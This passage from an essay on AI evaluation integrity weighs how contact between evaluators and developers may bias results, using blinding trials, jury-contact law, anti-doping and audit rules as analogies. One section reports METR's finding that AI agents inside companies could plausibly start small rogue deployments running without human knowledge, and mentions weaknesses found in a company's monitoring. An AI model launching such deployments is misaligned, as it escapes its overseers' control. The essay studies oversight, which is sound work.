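Even with a finished set of 50 held-out problems, Epoch AI could detect only a large effect. Suppose o3's true score is 25%, and Epoch AI compares its results on those 50 problems with its results on 250 others. The difference between the two scores would have a standard error of almost seven percentage points, so it would have to exceed about 13 points to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The comparison would probably reveal a leak that had doubled the score, as training on Arena data did in the experiment, but it would usually miss one that had added five points.

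The comparison is also reliable only if the two groups of problems are equally hard. If the held-out problems were harder, an honest developer would look guilty, and if they were easier, a real leak could go undetected. Randomly splitting the original problems would avoid this, but only if Epoch AI had done so before OpenAI received them.

### Assessors who know which patients got the treatment

Evaluator influence is harder to measure than leakage because it works through human judgment. Medicine has the best data on a similar problem. In many clinical trials, an assessor has to decide whether a wound has healed or how well a patient can move. Assessors who know which patients received the new treatment may judge them more generously, so researchers often use blinding, which means withholding information that could bias someone's work.

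The most direct way to measure the bias is to have blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, found 21 such trials, with 4,391 patients. Only six had published usable results from both kinds of assessor, so the researchers got the rest mainly by writing to the people who ran the trials.

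For each kind of assessor, they calculated the odds ratio, which is the odds of failure among treated patients divided by the odds among the others. A value below 1 favours the treatment. They then divided the unblinded odds ratio by the blinded one. The average result was 0.64, so unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 36% on average. The 95% confidence interval was 0.43 to 0.96, so the average exaggeration could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 57%.

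Very few biased judgments were enough to produce this effect. In the typical trial, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed about 78% of patients, and changing the verdict on 3% of patients would have removed the bias. Suppose 100 patients get a useless treatment, another 100 get the usual care, and blinded assessors find that 50 in each group fail to recover. The odds ratio is 1. If an unblinded assessor counts six of the treated failures as recoveries, the odds of failure in that group fall from 50:50 to 44:56. Changing 3% of the verdicts therefore makes the treatment seem to reduce the odds of failure by 21%.

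An AI evaluator who marked six of 200 answers too generously would change the model's score by three percentage points. This would alter the conclusion only if the score was close to a threshold. Comparisons are easier to distort, because when an evaluator tests whether a new safeguard reduces the number of harmful answers, a few generous marks on one side can account for most of the apparent improvement. High agreement between two graders wouldn't rule this out, as the trials show.

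Hróbjartsson and colleagues also scored how involved each unblinded assessor was in the trial as a whole, a rough stand-in for how much the assessor wanted the treatment to work. Greater involvement was not associated with significantly more bias. This is the nearest the trial evidence comes to testing whether closer contact increases bias, but 21 trials are too few to rule out a real connection. Bias was larger where the outcome left more room for judgment, although that pattern could also be due to chance.

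The same kind of comparison gives similar results for other types of outcome. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) reports that unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations when they rated patients on a scale. They exaggerated the effect by 27% when they judged the timing of an event, such as a disease getting worse.

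### Why a larger study found no average effect

A much larger study, known as MetaBLIND, found that lack of blinding among assessors made no difference on average across 397 trials with subjective outcomes. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, examined 142 meta-analyses, each of which combines several trials of the same question, and compared the trials within each that used blinding with those that didn't. The effect of blinding assessors didn't clearly grow as outcomes became more subjective. Blinding patients or healthcare staff made no clear difference either.

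The two studies disagree even though Hróbjartsson co-wrote both. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) later reviewed 47 studies of blinding and calculated separate averages for the two kinds of comparison.

| What the researchers compared | Source | Trials | Unblinded odds ratio divided by blinded one (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of assessor within the same trial | Hróbjartsson and colleagues | 21 | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) |
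| Two kinds of assessor within the same trial | Pitre and colleagues | 83 | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |
| Different trials | Pitre and colleagues | 1,579 | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |
| Different trials, subjective outcomes only | Moustgaard and colleagues | 397 | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |

The most likely reason for the disagreement is that trials with and without blinding differ in other ways. Trials that blinded their assessors had about three times the odds of properly concealing which patients would go into which group. Poor concealment would normally make unblinded trials look too favourable, so it can't easily explain why MetaBLIND found no difference. But other differences could make unblinded trials look less favourable. Trials that imitate everyday medical practice, for example, may use blinding less often and also find smaller benefits, because patients outside a strict trial don't always take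 their medicine. Those smaller benefits could hide the exaggeration by unblinded assessors.

Mistakes about who was blinded would also hide an effect. Moustgaard and colleagues mostly had to judge blinding from published descriptions, which are often vague, and some assessors who started out blinded may have guessed the treatment later. If some "blinded" assessors actually knew which treatment each patient received, the difference between the two groups of trials would look smaller than it is.

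The smaller studies may exaggerate the problem for a different reason. Few trials use both kinds of assessor, and researchers may be more likely to use both when they already suspect bias. Fifteen of the 21 trials that Hróbjartsson and colleagues analysed involved surgery or another procedure, so they do not represent medicine as a whole.

Chance could explain much of what remains. Any average exaggeration from 4% to 14% falls within the confidence intervals of both Hróbjartsson's review and MetaBLIND. Pitre and colleagues calculated an average of 14% for comparisons within trials, which is at the top of that range. They rated this evidence as moderately certain and concluded that blinding has modest effects overall. Their review also found no effect in an adjusted comparison of different trials, but that comparison covers the same number of trials and meta-analyses as MetaBLIND, so it is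 probably the same result and shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

The comparisons within trials are better evidence that knowledge can bias an assessor, because blinded and unblinded assessors saw the same patients, but weaker evidence about how often this matters. The effects varied widely, and in six of the 21 trials unblinded assessors were no more optimistic than blinded ones, so the average effect is a poor guide to any particular assessor's bias.

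The trials behind these figures measured what happens when assessors know who got the treatment. AI evaluators nearly always know whose model they are testing, so they are unblinded before any contact with the developer. Talking to the developer's staff could add to the bias, but no clinical figure shows by how much. It could also reduce the bias, if it corrected an evaluator's unfair suspicion of the company.

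The effect of contact also depends on the type of test. When a computer checks multiple-choice answers, the evaluator's feelings about the developer can't affect the scoring, so contact could change the results only through leaks or the evaluator's choice of what to measure. An embedded evaluator deciding whether a company's monitoring is adequate has to use judgment, much like a doctor assessing whether a patient has improved, and contact could bias that judgment.

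### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Someone who judges a company may also skew the results to keep its business. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The study randomly assigned half of 473 plants to a new system and left the rest under the existing one.

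The researchers changed four things at the plants under the new system. Each plant had to use an auditor they picked at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee that covered the cost of proper measurements. Independent technicians made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the technicians'.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was below the legal limit. The new system reduced these false reports by 80%. Many auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out about it.

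This is strong evidence that an auditor's position can distort results, but it doesn't isolate the effect of contact. Auditors under the old system spent only about three days a year at each plant. Some charged less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so they probably skipped some readings, which they could do without being friends with the plant manager. False reports fell sharply under the new system even though auditors still visited plants.

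The experiment doesn't establish that contact is harmless once the incentives are right. Assigning auditors at random also broke up existing relationships between auditors and plants, which may explain some of the improvement. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the four changes. They have some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself, but that evidence doesn't come from the randomised part of the experiment.

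Embedded evaluators differ from Gujarat's auditors most clearly in how they earn their money. According to its *Featured Research* page, METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, although developers have given it access to models and free use of them. Developers can still choose their evaluator, which plants could no longer do under Gujarat's new system. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. Evaluators' interviews also aren't independently repeated, whereas in Gujarat technicians returned a fortnight later to repeat a fifth of the auditors' checks.

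The size of the effect in Gujarat probably doesn't carry over to AI. Before the experiment started, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. There is no comparable agreement that AI evaluators falsify their findings. Formal rules may also not be enough, because Gujarat's audits were unreliable even though the old system limited how many years in a row an audit firm could work for the same plant and threatened inaccurate auditors with the loss of their licence.

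### METR's account of its own relations with developers

Evaluators rarely describe how a relationship with a developer affected their work, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) does. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked what confidential information it could disclose, and then published a joint report. The companies had no right to approve the public version, which METR considers an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

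METR says that its work depends on good relationships with the companies and that this affected the assessment in several ways. It let any company withdraw silently until that company had approved the release of confidential information, set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.

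METR mentions leaving out unflattering claims that were weak or irrelevant, which is normally good practice, but it describes no similar test for flattering claims. If an evaluator removes doubtful criticism but keeps doubtful praise, the report becomes too favourable, even though the evaluator can defend every sentence in it. METR may have been equally strict with both, but readers can't check because they don't know what it left out.

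The redactions raise the same problem. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. It acknowledges, however, that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. Readers have to trust METR's judgment of what was important, and its relationship with the companies might have influenced that judgment.

The right to withdraw silently could matter more than either of these. A company could read METR's private report before deciding whether to withdraw, much as developers running private tests on Chatbot Arena saw a score before deciding whether to publish it. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. The company with the worst results would have the strongest reason to withdraw, so the published report could make the industry look safer than it is, even if METR described the remaining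 four companies perfectly.

METR stands by its conclusions. It found that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It also found that the agents couldn't make such deployments highly robust. METR's relations with the companies evidently didn't prevent it from publishing an unwelcome finding about all of them, though the finding may have been easier to publish because it didn't single out any company.

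METR got much of its evidence through these same relationships. The companies let it read their models' unedited reasoning, which most outsiders never see. An Anthropic employee proposed a separate exercise, in which METR found weaknesses in the company's monitoring.

METR's account shows that relations with developers changed its process and some of its wording, but not how much they changed its conclusions. The usual remedies for unsupervised contact might not have helped much, because METR made these choices partly to preserve its working relationships and would have had the same reason to make them if someone had recorded every meeting.

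## When do other fields presume that contact has spoiled a result?

METR could not tell its readers how much its relations with developers had changed its conclusions, and courts and regulators often face the same problem. A juror who has discussed the case privately can't know how he would have voted otherwise. Several fields therefore decide in advance which side loses when nobody can determine the effect of the contact.

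American courts presume harm when someone speaks privately to a juror about a case, while anti-doping tribunals initially presume that the laboratory did its job properly. Audit rules forbid certain relationships almost regardless of whether they changed the accounts. But in all of these fields, the burden of proof shifts only when someone points to a specific event or relationship, rather than a general worry that something improper might have happened.

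### Private contact with a juror

The leading case on juries is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Remmer v. United States* (1954). During Remmer's trial for tax evasion, someone remarked to a juror that he could profit from a verdict in Remmer's favour. The juror, who later became the foreman, reported this to the judge. The judge told the prosecutors, and the FBI investigated. After reading its report, the judge and prosecutors apparently decided that the remark was a joke. Nobody told Remmer or his lawyers, who learned about it from the newspapers after the jury convicted him.

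The trial court refused him a new trial without holding a hearing, and an appeals court agreed because he had not shown that the incident harmed him. That was hard to show, because he had not known about the conversation or the investigation. The justices sent the case back. They held that any private communication with a juror about the pending case is "deemed presumptively prejudicial" unless it follows the court's known rules and instructions, "with full knowledge of the parties". The government can rebut the presumption, but it bears the heavy burden of showing that the contact was harmless, at a hearing in which the defendant can take part.

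Without the exception for known rules, the presumption would apply to every trial, because court officers have to speak to jurors about meals and timetables. Nobody suspects those conversations. The presumption covers contact outside the rules that at least one side did not know about. This is close to unsupervised contact, but it also includes contact that some of the parties knew about. In Remmer's case, the judge and the prosecutors knew about the remark and had a report on it, but the verdict was still open to challenge because the defence had not been told. A log of contact between evaluators and a developer has the same weakness if only the developer can read it.

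The presumption also applies regardless of which result the contact seemed to favor. Whoever approached the juror seemed to want an acquittal, and the jury convicted. But a juror under investigation might lean towards conviction to prove his honesty, and the U.S. Supreme Court thought that sending an FBI agent to investigate him during the trial was "bound to impress the juror". The investigation had itself become a source of influence. A developer could influence an evaluator in the same way by questioning them about a suspected leak halfway through an assessment.

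The trial judge then held a hearing and found the incident entirely harmless. In a second decision two years later, also called *Remmer v. United States*, the justices said that they had wanted the judge to explore "the entire picture", including the fact that the juror spent the rest of the trial not knowing how the investigation had ended. They ordered a new trial because neither the juror nor anyone else could say that the episode hadn't affected his freedom of action. A prosecutor would find that standard very hard to meet, since it requires proving that something had no effect on a person's state of mind.

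In two cases from the 1960s, the justices presumed prejudice and didn't let the government rebut it. *Opening Pandora's Jury Box* (Helgason, 2020) calls this "per se" prejudice, which works like a conclusive presumption. In one case, a bailiff told a juror that the defendant was wicked and guilty. In the other, two deputy sheriffs who were the prosecution's main witnesses also looked after the jurors, taking them to their meals and lodgings. The justices reversed the conviction even on the assumption that the deputies had never discussed the case with the jurors, because they thought continual association with the witnesses was damaging enough.

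Of the jury cases, the one involving the deputies is most like an embedded assessment, because an embedded evaluator spends weeks among the people whose work and statements he has to judge. But jurors don't need to meet witnesses outside the courtroom, whereas an embedded evaluator goes to the company partly to talk to its staff. If contact alone were enough to invalidate a result, no embedded assessment would be valid.

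### How later courts narrowed the rule

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith v. Phillips* (1982) concerned a juror in a New York murder trial who applied during the trial to work as an investigator for the District Attorney, whose office was prosecuting the case. The two prosecutors learned of the application more than a week before the trial ended. They told their colleagues not to contact him, but they didn't tell the judge or the defence, even though three alternate jurors were available to replace him.

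After the conviction, the trial judge questioned those involved and found beyond a reasonable doubt that the juror's job application had not influenced the verdict. A federal court later found too little evidence that the juror was actually biased, but treated him as biased anyway because an average person in his position would expect the verdict to affect his chances of getting the job. An evaluator who hopes the developer will hire them or invite them back to test the next model is in a similar position.

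The justices rejected this approach by six votes to three. They said their usual remedy for alleged bias was a hearing at which the defendant has "the opportunity to prove actual bias". Courts can't shield jurors from every influence, so few verdicts would survive if every potentially compromising situation required a new trial. The defendant, Phillips, argued that a juror's own account was worthless because people justify themselves. The justices replied that an honest person trying to keep an oath is well placed to say whether he is biased. The medical trials of blinding give Phillips's argument some support, because assessors who exaggerated a treatment's benefit probably didn't all do so on purpose.

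The 1982 decision seems to reverse the burden of proof. In Remmer's case the government had to prove that the contact was harmless, but in 1982 the defendant had to prove bias. Two features of the case make the reversal less clear. The trial judge had already found no influence by the highest standard of proof, so the burden hardly affected the outcome. The case had also come from the state courts, and federal law required federal judges to presume that the state judge's findings were correct. Justice O'Connor joined the majority but wrote separately that courts could still infer bias in some cases.

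In *United States v. Olano* (1993), two alternate jurors sat in on the jury's deliberations. The Supreme Court said the ultimate question was whether the intrusion had affected the deliberations and, through them, the verdict. It declined to presume such an effect because it saw too little risk in the alternates' presence.

The lower courts have never agreed on how much of the presumption remains. Helgason sorts the federal appeals courts, known as circuits, by which of the three decisions they follow. The Fourth Circuit applies the presumption to almost any contact that is more than innocuous. It overturned a conviction for facilitating animal fighting because a juror had looked up "sponsor", a word in the definition of the crime, on Wikipedia. In *United States v. Kenneth Jones*, the same court said that an alleged photographing incident entitled the defendants to the presumption and a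 hearing.

The Seventh Circuit also requires little of the defendant. In one case, a juror reported that someone had written "GUILTY" in the notebook she used at the trial. No one had established who wrote the word or whether it changed anyone's vote. The government had the burden of showing that it did no harm, and couldn't because the trial court's record was incomplete. The Seventh Circuit concluded that only a mistrial would cure the problem.

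The Second Circuit asks how the contact would have affected a hypothetical average juror, so it doesn't have to determine what a real juror thought. The Third Circuit keeps the presumption in name but relies on questioning the jurors. It upheld a conviction even though one juror had posted updates about the trial on social media and another had heard from colleagues about the defendant's earlier convictions, which the judge had excluded from evidence. The Sixth Circuit gives the defendant a hearing but does not apply the presumption.

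Some courts treat jury tampering, such as bribes and threats, more strictly than ordinary contact with jurors. In *United States of America v. Michael Vernon Dutkel* (1999), the Ninth Circuit kept a strong presumption for tampering but accepted that ordinary contact deserved less scrutiny. It noted that the Fifth Circuit let trial judges put the burden on the defendant even where one juror had received threatening phone calls. In *Enrique Godoy v. Marion Spearman* (2017), the Ninth Circuit corrected a California court for misapplying the presumption. The state court had agreed that the presumption applied, but held that it was rebutted because the defendant's own evidence didn't prove harm, which the presumption should have relieved the defendant of having to prove.

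The First Circuit has declined to apply the presumption to every outside contact. It described the matter as under ongoing debate, according to the Justice Department's brief in *Tejeda v. United States*. A defendant's chance of a new trial can therefore depend on where the court sits, more than seventy years after the Supreme Court announced the rule.

### Influence on the jurors or on the verdict

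Even courts that put the burden on the government disagree about whether it must disprove any effect on the jury's discussions or only an effect on the verdict. The contact may have affected the discussions without changing the verdict.

In November 2023 a jury in Tennessee convicted Erik Maund of conspiring to commit murder for hire. Court staff later discovered that the evidence binders in the jury room had contained nine exhibits that the judge had never admitted, and that three admitted exhibits were missing. One of the nine was a recording in which one co-defendant said that another, Adam Carey, hadn't known about the matter they were discussing. This went against Maund's defence that the two co-defendants had decided on the murders by themselves. The judge questioned the jurors, found that at least one had read the transcript, and ordered a new trial.

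The Sixth Circuit reversed that order in February 2026. It accepted that the recording might have mildly weakened one of Maund's defences, but thought the other evidence was so strong that the jury would have convicted him anyway. In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, his lawyers Hudson, Froehle and Thomas (2026) asked the Supreme Court to hold that influence on the deliberations is enough. They are arguing for a client, but the disagreement they describe between the circuits is real. They place the First, Second and Ninth Circuits on their side and the Third, Sixth and Tenth on the other.

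The Sixth Circuit's test is close to the definition of a compromised result, since both depend on whether the conclusion would have changed. The test is easier to apply to a numerical score, because an analyst can sometimes remove the leaked questions and see whether the model still ranks first. It is more speculative for a jury, because nobody can remove a recording's influence from the jury's discussion. It is almost as speculative when an embedded evaluator has judged a company's monitoring to be adequate after months of conversation with the people who built it. For that kind of finding, it may be easier to answer the question Maund's lawyers prefer, which is whether the contact affected the reasoning.

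Courts do set aside verdicts because of contact with jurors, even after very expensive trials. On 13 May 2026 the South Carolina Supreme Court overturned Alex Murdaugh's convictions for murdering his wife and son, because the county clerk had attacked his credibility in remarks to jurors. Bloomberg Government's *Alex Murdaugh Murder Conviction Tossed on Clerk Interference* (2026) reports that the clerk's conduct triggered a presumption that the verdict had been influenced, which the state could not rebut. Ankney, in *South Carolina Supreme Court Announces Formal Adoption of Fourth Circuit's Three-Step Cheek*, explains that the court adopted the Fourth Circuit's test. The defendant must first show that the contact was more than innocuous. The presumption then arises automatically, and the prosecution must show no reasonable possibility that the contact influenced the verdict.

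The clerk, a court official whose job was to look after the trial, made her remarks without the judge or the lawyers knowing. The justices wrote that they were aware of the "time, money, and effort" spent on the trial but had no choice, according to the Washington Examiner's *South Carolina Supreme Court overturns Alex Murdaugh's murder conviction* (2026). In a footnote quoted by ABC News (2026), they called this a "murky area of law".

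### Anti-doping laboratories

Sport has a more precise rule than the jury cases, with the opposite presumption. Article 3.2 of the World Anti-Doping Code presumes that an accredited laboratory analysed and stored an athlete's sample according to the international standard for laboratories. The athlete can rebut this presumption, but must do more than show that the laboratory made a mistake.

The argument has three stages under the 2021 edition of the Code. First, the anti-doping authority produces a positive test from an accredited laboratory and relies on the presumption. Second, the athlete must show on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not) that the laboratory departed from the standard, and that the departure could reasonably have caused the positive test, though not that it did. Third, if the athlete succeeds, the authority must show to the panel's "comfortable satisfaction"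 that the departure did not cause the positive test. This level of proof lies between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the authority fails, the positive test can't support a finding of doping.

If a technician leaves an athlete's sample open beside a bottle of the same steroid that the laboratory later finds in it, contamination could reasonably explain the result, so the burden of proof shifts to the authority. The authority might then show that the sample also contained substances that only a human body produces when it breaks the steroid down, which could not have come from the bottle. If the technician had only written the wrong date on a form, the burden would not have shifted, because that error could not have caused the result.

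The middle stage, where the athlete must show that an error could plausibly have affected the result, filters out irrelevant errors without requiring proof that only the laboratory could supply. A similar test for an AI evaluation would require showing that the contact could plausibly have affected the result. An unrecorded conversation about the wording of secret test questions would meet this requirement if the developer was still training the model, but one about an unrelated matter such as parking would not.

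The Code also gives athletes the right to attend when the laboratory opens their second, or B, sample. Failure to notify them can shift the burden of proof to the authority if that failure could reasonably have caused the finding. According to the Code's commentary, the authority can meet this burden by showing, for example, that an independent witness watched the opening and analysis and saw no irregularities. A neutral observer can therefore make up for a party's absence.

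In a doping test, the athlete normally divides the urine between two bottles and seals both under an official's supervision before they go to the laboratory. An athlete who doubts the first result can ask for an analysis of the second bottle, known as the B sample. If the second analysis does not confirm the first, the finding does not stand. A held-out set serves a similar purpose in an AI evaluation, although its questions differ from those in the main set, whereas both bottles contain the same urine. The second analysis can expose a mistake made after the split, but not one made before it, such as contamination of the collection cup. A held-out set has the same limit if the evaluator separates it too late.

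### Government contracts

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), an agency of the US Congress, hears complaints from companies that lost bids for federal contracts. A losing bidder normally has to show that the government's error damaged its chances, but GAO relaxes this requirement when the winner had an organisational conflict of interest.

Such conflicts come in three forms. A company may have received useful information that its competitors lacked, perhaps because it was already working inside the agency. It may have helped write the rules of the competition. Or it may have to judge its own work, or a sister company's, under the new contract. AI evaluation has an equivalent of each. Chatbot Arena gave some developers much more data than others. OpenAI commissioned the FrontierMath problems on which it then reported a score. An evaluator that had advised a developer on its monitors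 would be judging its own advice if it later assessed those monitors.

GAO requires "hard facts" before it presumes that a conflict harmed the competition, and suspicion or inference isn't enough. The complaining company has to identify the contract, employee or document that created the conflict. Once it does, the government must show that the conflict did no harm, for example because the information was already public, out of date or irrelevant to the bids. GAO also gives considerable weight to a contracting officer's thorough investigation of the conflict, so an agency that investigated at the time is in a much better position than one that did so only after a complaint.

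If the agency can't answer, GAO may recommend that it exclude the conflicted company, give the missing information to all the bidders or repeat the competition. These recommendations aren't legally binding, but agencies nearly always follow them. An agency can also formally waive a conflict when it decides that going ahead serves the government's interest, which leaves a written record that someone accepted the risk.

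Giving everyone the same information works well when the problem is fairness between competitors, but not when the aim is to measure ability. If an evaluator responded to a leak by sending the questions to every developer, no company would have an advantage, but the scores would no longer show what any of the models could do.

GAO has also distinguished between conflicts that a firewall can fix and those it can't. A firewall may stop employees who know secret information from passing it to colleagues writing the bid. But GAO has found firewalls virtually irrelevant when the concern is a company's objectivity, because the whole company benefits from a favourable judgment no matter which employees make it. Test leakage and evaluator influence differ in the same way. An evaluator can keep the secret questions from staff who talk to the developer, but the whole organisation still has an interest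 in being invited back.

### Company audits

Auditors work in much the same way as embedded evaluators, more so than people in other fields. They spend weeks in a client's offices, use its systems and question its staff, mostly without outside observers. Under US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, this contact creates no presumption against their report. The rules focus on auditors' other relationships with the client.

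Under Rule 2-01, the SEC will not recognise auditors as independent if they can't exercise objective and impartial judgment, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that they can't. An auditor can therefore fail the test on appearance alone. The rule also lists specific relationships that break independence, including owning the client's shares, accepting fees that depend on the outcome and keeping the client's books. The lead partner must leave the audit after five years, and members of the audit team generally have to wait a year before taking a senior financial reporting job at the client.

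For these listed relationships, the rule works much like a conclusive presumption. An auditor who owns shares in the client can't defend the audit by showing that the accounts were correct. However, a firm keeps its independence if the employee concerned didn't know about the circumstances that caused the breach, and the firm corrected it promptly and had adequate systems for preventing such breaches.

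A breach discovered years later is harder to deal with, because investors have already relied on the accounts. Companies must file accounts examined by an independent auditor, so a serious breach can leave them without valid audits for the years affected. In April 2013 the accounting firm KPMG learned that one of its partners had been giving confidential information about clients to a friend, who used it to trade shares. KPMG resigned as auditor of Herbalife and Skechers and withdrew its reports on several years of their accounts, though it said it had no reason to believe the accounts were wrong. Herbalife hired PwC to audit three of those years again. PwC finished in December 2013 and found nothing that required a material change.

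So Herbalife had to pay for a second audit of accounts that turned out to be sound. When a breach is discovered late, the auditor and the client's audit committee often consider it and conclude that the auditor stayed objective. This is cheaper than a second audit, but both parties making the decision would prefer to keep the original one.

The audit rules show that a field can accept months of close, unrecorded contact if it is strict about money and careers, but not that the contact is harmless. Regulators also worry about familiarity, which is why they set a five-year limit on lead partners. The limit depends only on time, so an auditor who has become too trusting after two years can stay, while one who is still sceptical after five must leave.

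### Drug approval

In the late 1980s, investigators found that some generic drug makers had bribed reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and some had submitted false data. The FDA responded in 1991 with what became known as the Application Integrity Policy. The policy applies when a company's wrongful acts, such as fraud, bribery or false statements, raise significant questions about the reliability of its data.

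The FDA then stops reviewing the scientific content of the affected applications, without having to show that the particular numbers in them are false. The company has to cooperate with investigators, identify the people involved, commission an outside audit and carry out a plan to correct the problems. The FDA resumes its review only when it is satisfied that it can rely on the data. Otherwise, it can refuse or withdraw approval, and the company may have to repeat its studies. In 2009 the FDA applied the policy to the Indian company Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib and stopped reviewing applications that relied on the plant's data.

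The policy is broader than the other rules because one proven deception can cast doubt on data from other studies. This makes sense for deliberate misconduct, since people who falsified one test were able and willing to falsify more, but it would make less sense for an engineer who accidentally saw a page of test questions. The policy therefore requires wrongdoing, while the jury presumption does not.

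A clinical trial can also lose its value without any false data. Orexigen, the maker of the weight-loss drug Contrave, ran a trial called LIGHT to check whether the drug increased the risk of heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease. About 8,900 patients took either Contrave or a placebo. While the trial continued, the FDA used early results, taken after a quarter of the planned number of these events, to decide whether to approve the drug. Only a small group was supposed to see those results, because patients and doctors who learned that one treatment was doing better might change their behaviour.

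The early results favoured Contrave, with 35 events among patients taking the drug and 59 among those taking the placebo. The results reached more people inside Orexigen than planned, and in March 2015 the company made them public in connection with a patent. The trial's academic leaders thought the disclosure had undermined the study, and it ended early. By the time half the planned events had occurred, the totals were 90 for Contrave and 102 for the placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of the planned events, patients on Contrave had done worse, with 55 events against 43.

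This reversal doesn't show that the disclosure biased the trial, because early results based on few events often swing widely, and many of the later events may have happened before March 2015. But patients and doctors who had read about a 41% lower risk had a reason to act on it, and the disclosure could not be undone. Orexigen could not repair the trial by verifying the events already recorded, because the problem was with the data still to come. The FDA required a new trial to settle the question of safety.

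An evaluator who shares interim scores with a developer creates a similar problem. The developer may adjust the model, argue for a different set-up or lose interest in helping, and the remaining results will then partly reflect that reaction.

### Which features carry over to AI evaluation

| Field | What triggers the rule | What the decision-maker presumes | Who must answer, and how strongly | If the answer fails |
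|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury trials | Private contact about the case, outside the court's rules | Harm to the defendant, in courts that keep the 1954 rule | The government, with a heavy burden; elsewhere the defendant must prove bias | New trial |
| Anti-doping | A laboratory error that could reasonably explain the positive test | At first that the laboratory complied; after the trigger, the burden moves | The authority, to the panel's comfortable satisfaction | The positive test falls |
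| US procurement | Hard facts showing a conflict of interest | Harm to the competition | The agency, by showing that the conflict had no effect | Exclusion, shared information or a new competition |
| Financial audits | A forbidden relationship, or one that an informed investor would distrust | Lack of independence, whatever the accounts show | The audit firm, within narrow exceptions | Possibly a new audit by another firm |
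| Drug approval (1991 policy) | Wrongful acts that put data in doubt | In effect, that the data are unreliable | The company, through an outside audit and corrective plan | Refusal, withdrawal or repeated studies |

LIGHT isn't in the table because no formal presumption determined what happened to the trial. The people responsible for it judged that they could no longer use it to answer the question it was designed for.

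The anti-doping rule is easiest to apply to AI tests with secret questions. If a critic showed a specific contact and a plausible way it could have changed the score, the burden of proof would shift to whoever could check the training data and logs. But someone would first have to find out about the contact, and informal contact, such as a lunch, leaves no record like the ones anti-doping laboratories must keep of how they handle each sample. Under the Seventh Circuit's approach, the party with the burden loses if the record is incomplete, which would give evaluators and developers a strong reason to keep records.

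Many model tests can also be repeated more faithfully than a jury trial. A second Murdaugh trial can't reproduce the first with the clerk's remarks removed, because the witnesses are older, the lawyers know one another's arguments and potential jurors have read about the case. An evaluator who suspects a leak can give the same version of a model new questions, often within days, provided that the developer has kept that version and the evaluator has equally difficult questions that nobody at the company has seen. Setting aside a doubtful score is therefore much less disruptive than setting aside a verdict, which weakens the main argument in the 1982 decision for tolerating contact.

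This advantage shrinks in an embedded assessment. An evaluator can repeat a technical test of a monitor, but can't interview the engineers again as if for the first time, and the company may have replaced the monitor in the meantime. A new team could repeat the whole assessment, as PwC repeated KPMG's audits. But PwC could examine the same invoices and bank statements as KPMG, whereas much of what an embedded evaluator learns comes from conversations.

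The jury presumption protects defendants because a wrongful conviction is considered worse than a retrial in criminal law, and it applies even when the tampering was meant to help them. In a Second Circuit case described by Helgason, someone tried to bribe the jury foreman to favour the defendant. The jury convicted anyway, and the defendant got a new trial because of the attempted bribe. AI evaluators would have to avoid a similar outcome, because if unsupervised contact automatically cancelled an evaluation, a developer that expected a bad report could arrange such contact to get rid of it. GAO's presumption avoids this risk because it works against the company that gained the advantage.

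In each of these fields, a judge, a sports tribunal, GAO, the SEC or the FDA also has the authority to decide whether a rebuttal is good enough. No such body hears both sides when Anthropic's critics and METR disagree about a redaction, or when OpenAI's critics doubt a benchmark score. OpenAI's board committee can consider Transluce's complaints, but it belongs to the organisation under assessment. Whether AI evaluation should have a presumption is a separate question, but without an outside body to apply it, each reader would have to decide whether the developer had rebutted it.

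## Should unsupervised contact trigger a presumption in AI evaluation?

In AI evaluation, a presumption of compromise would apply to one finding at a time. That finding would count as unproven until someone repeated or confirmed it, so a doubtful report that a model is safe would not count as evidence that the model is dangerous.

There are four main options for handling unsupervised contact. With no presumption, a finding stands unless a critic proves that contact changed it. A conclusive presumption cancels the finding after any unsupervised contact, while a rebuttable presumption only suspends it. A graded rule suspends findings after some types of contact but not others, depending on how easily the contact could have changed the result.

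### Three cases

Suppose an embedded evaluator spends an hour alone with an engineer, who says her team reviews every serious alert from a safety monitor within a day. Nobody records the conversation, and the evaluator reports that alerts get prompt attention. METR, which proposed private interviews in October, had already said that outsiders need staff interviews, among other things, to investigate serious AI incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

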